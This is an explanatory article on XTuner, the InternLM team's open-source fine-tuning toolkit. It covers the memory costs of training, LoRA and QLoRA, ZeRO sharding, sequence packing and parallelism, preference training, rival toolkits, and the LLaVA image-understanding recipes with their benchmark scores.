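# XTuner: the InternLM team's toolkit for fine-tuning open models

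## What XTuner is, and why fine-tuning needed so much memory

XTuner is an open-source toolkit for fine-tuning large language models. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new examples to adapt it to a particular task, subject or style of answering. The InternLM team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, which also trains the InternLM family of models, publishes XTuner under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The team released the first version, XTuner 0.x, on 30 August 2023 and advertised that it could fine-tune a model of 7 billion parameters on a graphics card with 8 GB of memory. In September 2025 the team released XTuner V1, a rebuilt engine for very large mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many sub-networks but use only a few of them for each piece of text.

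The InternLM team has separate tools for the steps after training. LMDeploy serves the trained model, which means loading it and using it to answer users' requests. OpenCompass evaluates the model, and already covered more than 50 datasets with about 300,000 questions when XTuner was first released.

A toolkit like XTuner depends on open weights, which are model parameters that anyone may download, run and train further. The parameters are the numbers, usually billions of them, that a model learned in its original training. Most organizations have nowhere near the resources for that training, but fine-tuning can work with a few thousand good examples. In 2023, the main obstacle for a small laboratory or company was therefore often the memory of its graphics processors (GPUs) rather than data.

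### Sixteen bytes per parameter

A model that only answers questions needs little memory beyond its parameters. In 16-bit precision each parameter takes 2 bytes, so a 7-billion-parameter (7B) model occupies 14 GB. Training requires much more. In each step the model runs on some examples (the forward pass), and a loss function measures how far its predictions are from the desired text. The software then works backwards through the layers to compute a gradient for every parameter, which indicates how to change that parameter to lower the loss. An optimizer, usually Adam, then updates the parameters. Adam keeps two running averages per parameter, called optimizer states, one of past gradients and one of their squares.

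Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, added up the memory needed for mixed-precision training, in which most of the arithmetic uses 16-bit numbers and the updates use 32-bit ones. The weights and gradients take 2 bytes each per parameter. A 32-bit copy of the weights and the two running averages take another 4 bytes each. The total is 16 bytes per parameter, or 112 GB for a 7B model. In 2023, data-centre GPUs typically had at most 80 GB, and the best consumer cards had 24 GB.

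That count leaves out activations, the intermediate results that the software keeps from the forward pass to compute gradients. They grow with the length of the text and the number of examples in a batch. For models built like GPT-2, Rajbhandari and colleagues' rule of thumb for the number of activations is 12 × width × batch size × sequence length × layers. For a 7B model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, a single example of 2,048 tokens (word pieces) produces about 3.2 billion numbers, or 6.4 GB. Gradient checkpointing reduces this by discarding most activations and recomputing them during the backward pass. In the paper's example of a 1.5B model with a batch of 32, it cuts activation memory from about 60 GB to about 8 GB but adds roughly a third more computation.

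### LoRA: training a small addition

Most of the 16 bytes are there only because the parameter is going to change. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed leaving the original parameters alone. Their hypothesis was that the change fine-tuning makes to a weight matrix has a low "intrinsic rank", meaning that the product of two thin matrices can approximate it well. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original matrix W and uses in its place

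W + (α/r)BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is small, and the constant α scales the addition. Training changes only A and B, which together are called an adapter. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model. After training, the user can add the scaled product BA to W, and the customized model then runs as fast as the original.

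A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a common size in 7B models, holds 16.8 million numbers. At rank 64, B and A hold 262,144 each, so training updates 524,288 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 3.1% as many. Only those numbers need gradients, 32-bit copies and optimizer states. If the same ratio held across a whole 7B model, the frozen weights would take 14 GB and the adapter, including its gradients, copies and optimizer states, about 3.5 GB, compared with 112 GB for full fine-tuning.

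Hu and colleagues reported that LoRA cut the memory needed to train GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, from 1.2 TB to 350 GB. At 2 bytes each, the model's weights alone occupy 350 GB. With LoRA, then, nearly all the remaining memory apart from activations holds weights that training doesn't change.

Memory is the more dependable reason to use LoRA, because the saving in computation is smaller and may not make training faster. *LoRA Without Regret* (John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines, September 2025) calculates the saving for a square matrix of width N. Full fine-tuning needs about 3N² multiplications per token: N² for the forward pass, N² to send the error signal back to earlier layers, and N² for the gradient of the matrix itself. LoRA avoids only the last of these and adds 6Nr for an adapter of rank r. For the 4,096-wide matrix at rank 64, that comes to about 70% of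 the original work. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) timed both methods on eight H200 GPUs and found that each step took almost the same time, although their configuration used only a small part of the chips' peak speed.

### QLoRA: shrinking the frozen model

In May 2023, three months before XTuner appeared, *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to reduce the memory taken up by the frozen weights. The method stores each one in 4 bits instead of 16 and trains a LoRA adapter on top.

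Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, so the choice of values matters. The software cuts each weight matrix into blocks of 64 numbers, divides each block by its largest absolute value so that all entries fall between −1 and 1, and rounds each entry to the nearest of the 16 values. The weights of a trained model cluster around zero in roughly a bell curve, so evenly spaced values would be wasteful. Dettmers and colleagues chose the values according to the quantiles of the normal distribution, so that about the same number of weights round to each one, and named the format 4-bit NormalFloat, or NF4. Across a range of models, the mean perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) was 27.41 with NF4 and 34.34 with ordinary 4-bit integers.

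Each block also needs its divisor to recover the original scale. A 32-bit divisor for every 64 weights adds half a bit per parameter. Double quantization compresses the divisors to 8 bits in groups of 256, which cuts the overhead to 0.127 bits per parameter and saves about 3 GB on a 65B model. A third component, paged optimizers, handles sudden peaks in memory use. When a long example fills the GPU's memory, the optimizer states move to the computer's ordinary memory and return when the update needs them. The evidence for paging is thin. Because paging is rare, Dettmers and colleagues gave no hard measurements, though they saw no slowdown for 65B models at a batch size of 16.

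QLoRA doesn't update the 4-bit weights. A typical update would be much too small to move a weight from one level to the next. When a layer runs, the software converts its stored weights back to 16 bits, multiplies, and adds the adapter's contribution. It converts them again in the backward pass, because the error signal has to travel through the frozen weights to reach the adapters in earlier layers, but it computes gradients only for the adapters. The adapters train with the rounding errors already in place, which gives them a chance to compensate for those errors.

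The paper reports that fine-tuning a 65B model took less than 48 GB of memory, the capacity of one professional card, compared with more than 780 GB for full fine-tuning. (The 780 GB figure works out to 12 bytes per parameter, which excludes the 32-bit copy of the weights.) A 33B model could train on a 24 GB consumer card in under 12 hours.

In the breakdown for a 7B model, the 4-bit base model took 5,048 MB, somewhat more than 4.127 bits per weight would imply, presumably because some parts stay in higher precision. A small adapter, 0.2% of the model's size, took 26 MB. The gradients of the adapter's inputs took 567 MB for one example, or 18 MB with gradient checkpointing. Making the adapter smaller therefore saves almost no memory, so Dettmers and colleagues could attach adapters to every linear layer. This matched the quality of full fine-tuning on LLaMA 7B, which could not be matched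 with adapters on only two of the attention matrices, the usual practice until then.

### How much quality the adapter gives up

Storing the model in 4 bits and training an adapter instead of the whole model could each reduce the quality of the fine-tuned model.

The first appears to be small. Dettmers and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA models from 7B to 65B and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. QLoRA averaged 53.1%, and LoRA on 16-bit models averaged 53.0%. More recent results look similar. In *AQLoRA* (2026), a paper proposing a faster variant, QLoRA scored 74.69 against 74.80 for 16-bit LoRA on the small model phi-1.5, and 83.25 against 84.0 on Llama-3.2-3B.

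The 2023 paper was less conclusive about the second loss than its abstract suggests. Its direct comparisons with full fine-tuning mostly involved models of up to 3 billion parameters, where the methods performed about equally. On the 11B version of T5, an older Google model, QLoRA scored 60.9 and a previously published full fine-tuning run scored 62.0. Dettmers and colleagues acknowledged that they had not shown that QLoRA matched full fine-tuning at 33B and 65B. Their best-known result, a chatbot that reached 99.3% of ChatGPT's score, is based on 80 prompts judged by GPT-4, with a margin of error of 4.4 points either way.

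Thinking Machines later tested when LoRA matches full fine-tuning, varying the rank from 1 to 512 and tuning the learning rate (the size of each update) separately for each setting. LoRA matched full fine-tuning when adapters covered all layers and had enough capacity for the data. It fell behind when the dataset exceeded that capacity, and in some cases when batches were large.

A rank-64 adapter on every layer of Llama-3.1-8B adds about 175 million parameters. Earlier research suggests that a network can store around 2 bits per parameter, and memorizing ordinary text takes at most about 1 bit per token, so the adapter could hold roughly 350 million tokens. This is a ceiling under long training and a poor guide to how fast the adapter learns, but most fine-tuning sets are well below it. The largest of the four used by O'Neill and colleagues had 15 million trained tokens.

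Reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores on its own answers, needs even less, since each answer yields perhaps one bit of information. Thinking Machines found that rank 1 was enough for mathematics problems. The review *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) cites similar findings, including one in which LoRA matched or slightly beat full fine-tuning when training LLaMA-7B on human preferences.

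O'Neill and colleagues, who work at the model-hosting company Baseten, ran the broadest recent test, training nine models from 0.6B to 32B on 5,000 examples from each of four real customer tasks. Full fine-tuning reached an equal or lower loss in all 72 matched comparisons, but its advantage was slight. LoRA at rank 64 kept a median of 98% of the improvement while training between 3.1% and 12.6% as many parameters. In a follow-up on a subset of the models, LoRA's answers were no worse in quality. However, the examples were unusually clean because each had already passed the customer's own evaluation, and messier data might give different results.

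In the same experiments, the best learning rate for LoRA was about 33 times the best rate for full fine-tuning (Thinking Machines found a factor of about 10), so using the same rate for both puts at least one at a disadvantage and makes the comparison misleading. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, saw this in 400-million-parameter models that classified prompts as safe or unsafe. Full fine-tuning led LoRA by 2 to 3 percentage points at conventional learning rates, but in the one architecture (of two) where they chose both rates by the same search, the gap closed.

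Poor tuning does not explain every gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning. Alderete and colleagues also review a 2024 study by Dan Biderman and others, in which LoRA trailed on code and mathematics with Llama-2-7B. Raising the rank to 256 closed the gap for instruction tuning but not for continued training on large bodies of text. The two methods can also produce different models that score equally. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that they leave weight matrices with very different structure, and linked the structure LoRA produces to forgetting of earlier abilities. However, O'Neill and colleagues measured about the same loss of general instruction-following under both methods, so the practical importance of this difference is unsettled.

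Training an adapter therefore works almost as well as training the whole model when the data is a few thousand examples of a well-defined task. Someone who wants to teach a model a large new body of material still has reason to train all of its weights, and needs the 112 GB of memory to do it.

### Sharding: splitting the load across GPUs

The usual way to train on several GPUs is data parallelism. Each GPU holds the entire model, processes different examples, and averages its gradients with the others. This speeds up training but doesn't reduce the memory each GPU needs, because every GPU still holds the full 112 GB.

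Sharding removes the duplicates. Rajbhandari and colleagues designed ZeRO, a sharding method that Microsoft distributes in its DeepSpeed library. It has three cumulative stages. Stage 1 splits the optimizer states and the 32-bit copy of the weights, so each GPU keeps and updates only its own portion. Stage 2 also splits the gradients. Stage 3 also splits the 16-bit parameters, so each GPU has to fetch the missing pieces of a layer just before using them and discard them afterwards. PyTorch, the most widely used framework for training neural networks, has its own version of full sharding, called FSDP.

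The paper's figures for a 7.5B model, in GB per GPU and without activations, show what each stage achieves:

| GPUs | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 4 | 52.5 | 41.3 | 30 |
| 16 | 35.6 | 21.6 | 7.5 |
| 64 | 31.4 | 16.6 | 1.9 |

Stages 1 and 2 move no more data between GPUs than ordinary data parallelism, while stage 3 moves 1.5 times as much. By the same formulas, a 7B model on eight GPUs needs 38.5 GB per card at stage 1, 26.3 GB at stage 2 and 14 GB at stage 3. A single well-equipped server can therefore run full fine-tuning, provided the activations also fit.

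ZeRO has nothing to shard across on a single GPU, and its first two stages save little memory with QLoRA because the adapter's gradients and optimizer states are already small. Sharding and QLoRA mostly serve people with different hardware. The 0.x toolkit, described in InternLM's guide *XTuner*, offers QLoRA, LoRA and full fine-tuning, with all three ZeRO stages as ready-made settings that the user selects with one command-line option.

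## 2023 to early 2025: fine-tuning language models, from one 8 GB GPU to many nodes

The laboratory's MMRazor and MMDeploy teams, whose earlier software compressed and deployed computer-vision models, built the first version of XTuner. InternLM's August 2023 release page suggested that even Google Colab's free GPUs could meet the 8 GB minimum for fine-tuning a 7B model. The toolkit also worked with other developers' models from the start, including Llama 2, ChatGLM2, Qwen and Baichuan.

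### A run from start to finish

Users of XTuner 0.x write little or no code. Each run follows a config, a file that sets the model, dataset, method and training settings. The toolkit comes with many configs. `xtuner list-cfg` lists them, and `xtuner copy-cfg` copies one for editing. The name `internlm2_7b_qlora_colorist_e5`, for example, gives the model, method, dataset and number of epochs (passes through the data).

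XTuner's *Quickstart* uses this config to teach InternLM2-Chat-7B to turn descriptions of colours into hexadecimal colour codes. The user downloads the model and the data, enters their locations in the config, picks the prompt template that matches the model, and then starts training with `xtuner train`. The template adds markers that separate the user's words from the model's, and these markers differ between model families. Before training, the model answered a request for a clear sky blue by describing cerulean. After 720 steps, which took 33 minutes, it answered "#0066dd".

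Training saves only the adapter. `xtuner convert pth_to_hf` converts it to the format of Hugging Face, whose libraries most open models use. The user can load the adapter alongside the original model, or run `xtuner convert merge` to add it to the model's weights and save a complete new model. `xtuner chat` starts a chat with either version, and LMDeploy can serve the merged model to other users.

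### Does a 7B model fit in 8 GB?

The release page gives no sequence length or measurement for the 8 GB figure, and nobody appears to have published a test of XTuner on an 8 GB card. The claim can still be checked by adding up the memory needed to fine-tune Llama 2 7B.

XTuner's config for training InternLM-7B on Alpaca, a set of short instructions and answers, uses typical settings. It stores the frozen weights in NF4 with double quantization, trains rank-64 adapters with a paged 32-bit Adam optimizer, and processes one sequence of 2,048 tokens at a time.

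Llama 2 7B has about 6.48 billion weights in its linear layers, which take 3.3 GB at 4.127 bits each. The input embeddings and the output layer, which convert tokens to vectors and back, stay unquantized and hold another 262 million parameters, which take 0.5 GB at 16 bits each.

Rank-64 adapters on every linear layer add 160 million parameters. This matches the adapter file in XTuner's *Llama-2-7b-qlora-moss-003-sft*, which is 640 MB in 32-bit numbers. During training, the adapter's weights, gradients and two running averages each take 4 bytes per parameter, or 2.6 GB in total.

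That makes 6.4 GB before the model has processed any text. With gradient checkpointing, the software keeps one vector of 4,096 numbers per token for each of the 32 layers, or about 262 KB per token. It also needs working space to recompute one layer at a time. At every position, it computes a score for each of the 32,000 vocabulary entries. *torchtune* (Obozov, Griot and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a fine-tuning library from Meta's PyTorch team, identifies this step as a frequent cause of memory peaks.

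| Memory for Llama 2 7B (GB) | 512 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layers in 4 bits | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Embeddings and output layer | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Adapter weights and gradients | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Adapter optimizer states | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Activations and output scores | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Total | 6.7 | 7.7 |

At 4,096 tokens the same calculation gives about 8.9 GB, so whether the run fits depends on sequence length. Even the shorter runs have less room than the table shows. The GPU's libraries take several hundred megabytes, and Dettmers and colleagues put the 4-bit base model at 5.0 GB, compared with 3.8 GB here. With their figure, the 512-token run needs about 7.9 GB and the 2,048-token run no longer fits.

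A user can free GPU memory in two ways. The paged optimizer can move up to 1.3 GB of optimizer states to the computer's ordinary memory, and reducing the rank from 64 to 16 saves 1.9 GB. The lower rank probably has little effect on performance, because Dettmers and colleagues found no relation between rank and final performance when adapters covered all layers. The 8 GB claim is therefore credible as a minimum for short examples, but a user who runs a standard config unchanged will probably need more.

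The available measurements also exceed 8 GB. In the log in XTuner's tutorial, memory use rises from 12,762 to 13,969, evidently in megabytes, although the tutorial doesn't state the sequence length. Part of the excess comes from InternLM2's vocabulary, which is nearly three times the size of Llama 2's and adds about 1 GB of embeddings. InternLM's later guide still repeats the 8 GB figure for InternLM2-7B.

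GPU memory use rose with sequence length in SWIFT's *Benchmark*, published by the developers of the rival toolkit ms-swift. LoRA training of a Qwen model with only 1.8 billion parameters took 7.0 GiB at a maximum length of 512 tokens, 10.7 GiB at 1,024 and 16.4 GiB at 2,048. The InternLM team used bigger hardware for its own showcase models. XTuner's command for reproducing the Llama 2 adapter, for example, uses eight GPUs.

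### From one card to several servers

The same `xtuner train` command runs on several GPUs if the user specifies how many, and on several servers if each is also given the address of the first. XTuner's *开源指令微调数据集(LLM)*, a guide to training on public datasets, gives an example that fully fine-tunes Mixtral 8x7B on two servers with eight GPUs each, using ZeRO stage 2. The example is useful mainly for its syntax, because stage 2 keeps a full copy of the 16-bit weights on every GPU. Mixtral's 47 billion parameters would take about 93 GB, more than an 80 GB card holds, so a real run would need stage 3.

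QLoRA needs far less hardware than full fine-tuning for DeepSeek-MoE, a smaller mixture-of-experts model. XTuner's release notes for January 2024 list 20 GB for QLoRA and four 80 GB GPUs for full fine-tuning. Both figures are plausible, because all of the model's roughly 16 billion parameters must be in memory even though it uses only some of them for each token. In 4-bit form they take a little over 8 GB, which leaves room for an adapter and activations on a 24 GB consumer card. Full fine-tuning at 16 bytes per parameter needs 256 GB, or 64 GB per card when stage 3 splits everything across four cards.

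### Packing short examples

Sharding makes large models fit, but GPUs still waste work on padding. A GPU processes a batch as a rectangular grid with one example per row, and the software fills the shorter rows with padding tokens. If a batch holds examples of 100, 200, 300 and 2,000 tokens, only 2,600 of its 8,000 positions contain text. McCormick (2026) explains that the GPU does the full computation for the rest, even if a mask keeps the padding out of the results.

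Packing avoids this by joining examples end to end until they fill a row. XTuner's Alpaca config turns it on with the `pack_to_max_length` setting. Obozov and colleagues measured the benefit in their own library, using Alpaca and a single H100 GPU. Packing examples into sequences of 2,048 tokens sped up full fine-tuning of Qwen3 8B from 3,037 to 8,094 tokens per second, while memory use rose from 64 to 76 GB. The 0.6B model trained nearly twelve times as fast. Alpaca's examples are short, so a dataset of long documents would gain much less.

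Packing can mix unrelated examples in the attention step, where each token draws on the tokens before it in the row. A mask can block these links, but NVIDIA's *Sequence Packing* notes that the computation for attention then grows with the square of the whole row's length. Sixteen packed examples of 128 tokens involve about 4.2 million pairs of tokens, compared with 262,144 if each example is treated separately.

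Variable-length attention does this by giving the GPU the start and end positions of each example. XTuner offers it as a separate setting, which the Alpaca config doesn't include. McCormick advises against expecting a large improvement, and the arithmetic supports this for short rows, since comparing tokens with one another makes up less than a tenth of the computation in a 7B model at 2,048 tokens. The more certain benefit is that the model never uses one example as context for another.

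### Splitting long sequences

Long documents cause the opposite problem. Even with gradient checkpointing, a 7B model saves 262 KB of activations per token, or 275 GB for a million-token sequence. ZeRO doesn't reduce this memory, because it keeps each sequence whole on one GPU.

In April 2024 the team added sequence parallelism, which gives each GPU a slice of the sequence. Most operations in a language model handle each token independently, but attention needs data from the other slices. Before attention, the GPUs exchange data so that each one has every token but only some of the attention heads, which work independently of one another. Afterwards they exchange the results so that each GPU has its own slice again. Splitting the sequence across sixteen GPUs reduces the 275 GB to about 17 GB each.

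These exchanges take time. *Hierarchical Balance Packing*, a 2025 paper on long-context fine-tuning, lists the extra communication and uneven workloads across GPUs among the inefficiencies of training on a mixture of long and short examples. A user with mostly short examples has no reason to turn on sequence parallelism.

### Speed and cost on A100s

XTuner's *速度基准* ("speed benchmark") reports how fast the toolkit ran full fine-tuning on A100 GPUs with 80 GB each:

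| Sequence length | Llama 2 7B: GPUs | Tokens per GPU per second | Llama 2 70B: GPUs | Tokens per GPU per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8k | 8 | 3,028 | 32 | 217 |
| 32k | 8 | 2,234 | 32 | 301 |
| 128k | 8 | 949 | 32 | 145 |
| 256k | 8 | 540 | 32 | 64 |
| 1M | 32 | 134 | 64 | 22 |

At 8k, training Llama 2 7B on 100 million tokens takes about 33,000 GPU-seconds, or 9.2 GPU-hours. Eight GPUs would finish in 69 minutes. If a GPU rents for $2 an hour, the run costs about $18. The same amount of text takes 128 GPU-hours with the 70B model, and 208 GPU-hours with the 7B model at a length of one million, because each token has to attend to so many others. (The 70B model ran faster at 32k than at 8k, and the documentation doesn't explain why.)

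The 7B run at 8k reached 185 trillion operations per second on each GPU, or 59% of the A100's peak for 16-bit arithmetic. That figure appears to include the operations spent recomputing activations for gradient checkpointing. Without them, the share is about 45%.

These are the team's own measurements, and they cover only speed. The team filled the long sequences by joining short Alpaca examples, so the results don't show how well a model learns from long documents.

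### Preference training

The features so far support supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce example answers. In July 2024 the team added methods that learn from pairs of answers, one preferred to the other. A reward model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score, and those scores can then guide reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model to make preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely, relative to a frozen copy of the original. ORPO combines preference training with supervised fine-tuning and needs no frozen copy. All three work with packing and sequence parallelism in XTuner. In February 2025 the team added support for OREAL, a reinforcement-learning method for mathematical reasoning.

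Developers also use preference training to teach models to refuse harmful requests, but later fine-tuning can weaken that behaviour even when the new data is harmless. Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* that much of the damage came from poor training settings. Better choices of learning rate, batch size and number of steps reduced unsafe answers from 16% to about 5% without making the models less useful. Anyone who fine-tunes a model with XTuner or a similar toolkit should therefore test its safety again.

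### What XTuner itself added

Most of the memory saving on a single GPU came from other developers' libraries. The Alpaca config imports 4-bit storage and the paged optimizer from Tim Dettmers's bitsandbytes, and adapters from Hugging Face's PEFT. Its settings also largely follow the QLoRA paper, including the rank of 64, the scaling constant of 16, the learning rate of 0.0002 and the 16 sequences per update. A competent programmer could have used the same libraries to train a 7B model in about the same memory without XTuner.

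XTuner reduced that programmer's work. Public datasets store conversations in many different formats, and XTuner has functions that convert them to a common one, apply the right template and pack the results. It also automatically substitutes faster GPU code, such as FlashAttention. Its configs gave beginners settings that others had already tested. Combining packing, sharding and sequence parallelism for users with many GPUs was more substantial engineering.

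Other toolkits offered many of the same features. Obozov and colleagues describe Axolotl as a community project built around configuration files, and Unsloth as specialized for fast LoRA and QLoRA on consumer hardware. When they trained Qwen3 8B with LoRA on one H100, Unsloth used 16.8 GB of memory and processed 1,836 tokens per second, Axolotl used 27.9 GB and processed 1,609, and their own toolkit, torchtune, used 17.2 GB and processed 2,745.

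ms-swift, from Alibaba's ModelScope team, has the widest coverage of these toolkits. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *SWIFT*, a paper its developers have since updated, count more than 550 language models and 200 multimodal ones. By their account LLaMA-Factory handles over 100 language models and has a web interface, which spares users the command line. Their feature table credits LLaMA-Factory, Axolotl and ms-swift alike with LoRA, QLoRA, DPO and ORPO, so XTuner's list of methods didn't set it apart.

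Neither paper includes XTuner in its comparisons, and in both the developers compared their own product with its rivals. The InternLM team did the same when it tested XTuner's speed against LLaMA-Factory. It used one fixed version of LLaMA-Factory and PyTorch 1.13, which dates from 2022, so the result is weak evidence of how the current versions compare. Without an independent test of all these toolkits on the same hardware, nobody can say how much faster or cheaper XTuner was than the alternatives.

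Usage figures are also hard to interpret. Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source software, recorded 4,387 stars (bookmarks by GitHub users) and 331 forks (copies of the code) for XTuner in March 2025. By 22 November 2026, XTuner had 5,224 stars and 466 forks. Stars accumulate over time and don't measure current use. PyPI, the standard Python package index, counted 783 downloads in the latest month, but the newest version there was still 0.2.0, so that count excludes anyone who installs the rebuilt engine from GitHub.

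XTuner's development has sped up, while questions from the public have almost stopped. In the year to November 2026, 32 contributors made 760 changes to the code on GitHub, about half of all the changes in the project's history. Users and developers opened only 9 issues (questions and bug reports) in that year, out of 442 since 2023.

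## From December 2023: teaching language models to read images with the LLaVA recipes

In December 2023, XTuner added support for vision-language models, which can answer questions about pictures. Two months earlier, *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) had shown that a very simple link between an existing image encoder and an existing language model could outperform more elaborate designs. The XTuner team adopted the paper's model, LLaVA-1.5, and made its parts interchangeable, so users could give other language models the same ability.

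### One image, 576 tokens

LLaVA-1.5 has three parts. The image encoder is CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions. The language model is Vicuna, a version of Llama fine-tuned on conversations. The third part, a small network called the projector, sits between them.

Suppose a user supplies a photo of a bus and asks what colour it is. The software scales the photo to 336 by 336 pixels, and CLIP divides it into 576 squares of 14 by 14 pixels, in 24 rows of 24. CLIP's 24 layers turn each square into a vector of 1,024 numbers that also reflects the rest of the picture.

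The language model can't use these vectors directly, because its own word vectors have a different length and meaning, so the projector converts them. In the 13B model, it turns 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers into 576 vectors of 5,120, according to *X-LLaVA* (2024), a paper on a bilingual version. In a 7B model, the new vectors have 4,096 numbers each. The software puts the converted vectors in the prompt where the image belongs, and the language model processes them like any other tokens, although they match no word in its vocabulary.

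The question about the bus adds perhaps ten tokens, so the image makes up nearly all of the input. A 7B model with gradient checkpointing keeps 262 KB of activations per token, so one image adds about 150 MB.

The original LLaVA, described in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), used a single matrix as its projector. LLaVA-1.5 uses two, with a nonlinear function called GELU between them, according to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026), which still uses the model as a baseline. Liu and colleagues added their improvements one at a time and tracked the score on MME, a test of yes-or-no questions about images. The second matrix raised the score only from 1,324 to 1,355, while adding one dataset of short questions and answers had raised it from 810 to 1,197. On MM-Vet, which tests open-ended conversation, the largest gain came from replacing the 7B language model with a 13B one (31.1 to 36.1).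 Better data and a better language model therefore seemed likely to help more than a more complex projector, and XTuner's later models varied the data and the language model.

The fixed resolution is a weakness, since small print in a large photo disappears when the software shrinks the photo. Liu and colleagues also tried encoding an image in several tiles, which raised the 13B model's MM-Vet score to 39.4 but produced more tokens. XTuner's Llama 3 and Phi-3 models kept the single 336-pixel image.

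### The two training stages

CLIP and the language model are already trained, but the projector starts with random weights. LLaVA training therefore begins with an alignment stage that trains the projector alone, then trains the projector and language model together in an instruction stage.

The alignment stage uses 558,000 images with short captions. The language model predicts each caption from the visual tokens, and the software adjusts only the projector to reduce the error. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes the aim as producing visual embeddings that the language model can use.

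The instruction stage uses 665,000 examples, mostly questions and answers about images from public collections such as COCO and Visual Genome. GPT-4 wrote many of the conversations without seeing the pictures, working from captions and the positions of objects. Liu and colleagues trained the whole language model at this stage and kept CLIP frozen. XTuner's recipes train different parts, and some use more data:

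| Model | Captions (alignment) | Examples (instruction) | Language model (instruction) | CLIP (instruction) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, original | 558,000 | 665,000 | Full | Frozen |
| LLaVA-InternLM2-7B | 558,000 | 665,000 | QLoRA | LoRA |
| LLaVA-Llama-3-8B | 558,000 | 665,000 | Full | LoRA |
| LLaVA-Llama-3-8B-v1.1 | 1,246,000 | 1,268,000 | Full | LoRA |
| LLaVA-Phi-3-mini | 1,246,000 | 1,268,000, twice | Full | Full |

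All five freeze both CLIP and the language model during alignment.

XTuner's *多模态数据集 (VLM)* ("multimodal datasets") describes the InternLM2 recipe. Each stage is one `xtuner train` command with its own config, and the second config loads the projector that the first run saved. The guide's example checkpoint comes from step 5,198, which is consistent with one pass through 665,000 examples in batches of 128. Users can substitute their own data, with one image per example, or another language model. A new language model needs a new projector, because the old one produces vectors for a different model's input space.

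XTuner's *llava-internlm2-7b* release is small because it contains only the projector and two adapters, one for the language model and one for CLIP. Users download the two original models separately.

After the alignment stage alone, a model can answer some questions about an image. Liu and colleagues showed their model a picture of a man in a yellow shirt at this stage and asked for the shirt's colour in a single word or phrase, and it answered "Yellow." InternLM's course on XTuner therefore slightly overstates the limitation when it teaches that an aligned model will answer any question with a caption. A useful assistant still needs the second stage, because captions contain few examples of following instructions.

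### What the training costs

XTuner's guide runs both stages on eight GPUs with ZeRO stage 2 but doesn't name the type of GPU or give a training time. The best available figures are from Liu and colleagues' own training, which took about 6 hours for alignment and 20 hours for instruction tuning on eight A100s. That is about 208 GPU-hours, or roughly $420 at $2 per GPU-hour.

Alignment takes little memory, partly because the projector is small. With a middle layer of 4,096 numbers, the projector for a 7B model has about 21 million parameters, 0.3% as many as the language model. Training them takes 0.34 GB of memory, on top of 14 GB for the frozen language model and well under 1 GB for CLIP. Fully fine-tuning the language model would take 112 GB.

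As with LoRA, the saving in computation is smaller, about a third, because the error signal still has to pass through the frozen language model to reach the projector. Liu and colleagues' times work out to 0.31 GPU-seconds per example for alignment and 0.87 for instruction tuning, a larger difference than freezing alone would produce. Most of the rest probably comes from captions being much shorter than conversations.

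Training the projector first also keeps the language model from adjusting its weights to the meaningless visual tokens that an untrained projector produces.

The design also needs comparatively little data. InstructBLIP, an earlier model with a more complex connector, used 129 million image-text pairs for its first stage, and Qwen-VL used 1.4 billion. Liu and colleagues found that randomly discarding up to 75% of LLaVA's training mixture didn't significantly reduce performance.

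Someone with one GPU can skip alignment by starting from an already trained projector, such as the one the team published for Llama 3, XTuner's *llava llama 3 8b v1 1 pretrain*. The instruction stage still needs far more than the 8 GB of GPU memory advertised for text-only training. In the community tutorial *Llama3-Tutorial之XTuner微调Llama3图片理解多模态*, QLoRA training of the Llama 3 version used about 47 GB on a single A100. The run took 30 minutes, but it used a small set of examples repeated 200 times, so that isn't a useful estimate for a real project.

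Training the entire language model takes several GPUs. Proginn's *llava-llama-3-8b-v1_1* (2024) reproduces the commands for v1.1, which use eight GPUs with ZeRO stage 2. According to the formulas for that stage, an 8B model then needs about 30 GB of memory per GPU, not counting activations.

### The released models

The team released LLaVA-InternLM2 in 7B and 20B versions in January 2024, and the Llama 3 and Phi-3 models in April. The scores below, from XTuner's model cards, show how small open models performed in early 2024. MMBench and SEED-Bench use multiple-choice questions to test general image understanding, and HallusionBench tests whether a model wrongly relies on patterns from its training instead of the image.

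| Model | MMBench, English test | SEED-Bench, images | HallusionBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, XTuner's own run | 67.7 | 66.4 | 46.2 |
| LLaVA-InternLM2-7B | 73.3 | 71.2 | 46.8 |
| LLaVA-InternLM2-20B | 75.1 | 70.2 | 47.7 |
| LLaVA-Llama-3-8B | 68.9 | 69.8 | 47.3 |
| LLaVA-Llama-3-8B-v1.1 | 72.3 | 70.1 | 47.7 |
| LLaVA-Phi-3-mini | 69.2 | 70.0 | 49.8 |

XTuner's run of LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 66.4 on SEED-Bench images and 32.2 on MM-Vet, compared with 66.1 and 31.1 in Liu and colleagues' paper. XTuner therefore reproduced the original recipe's quality on those tests.

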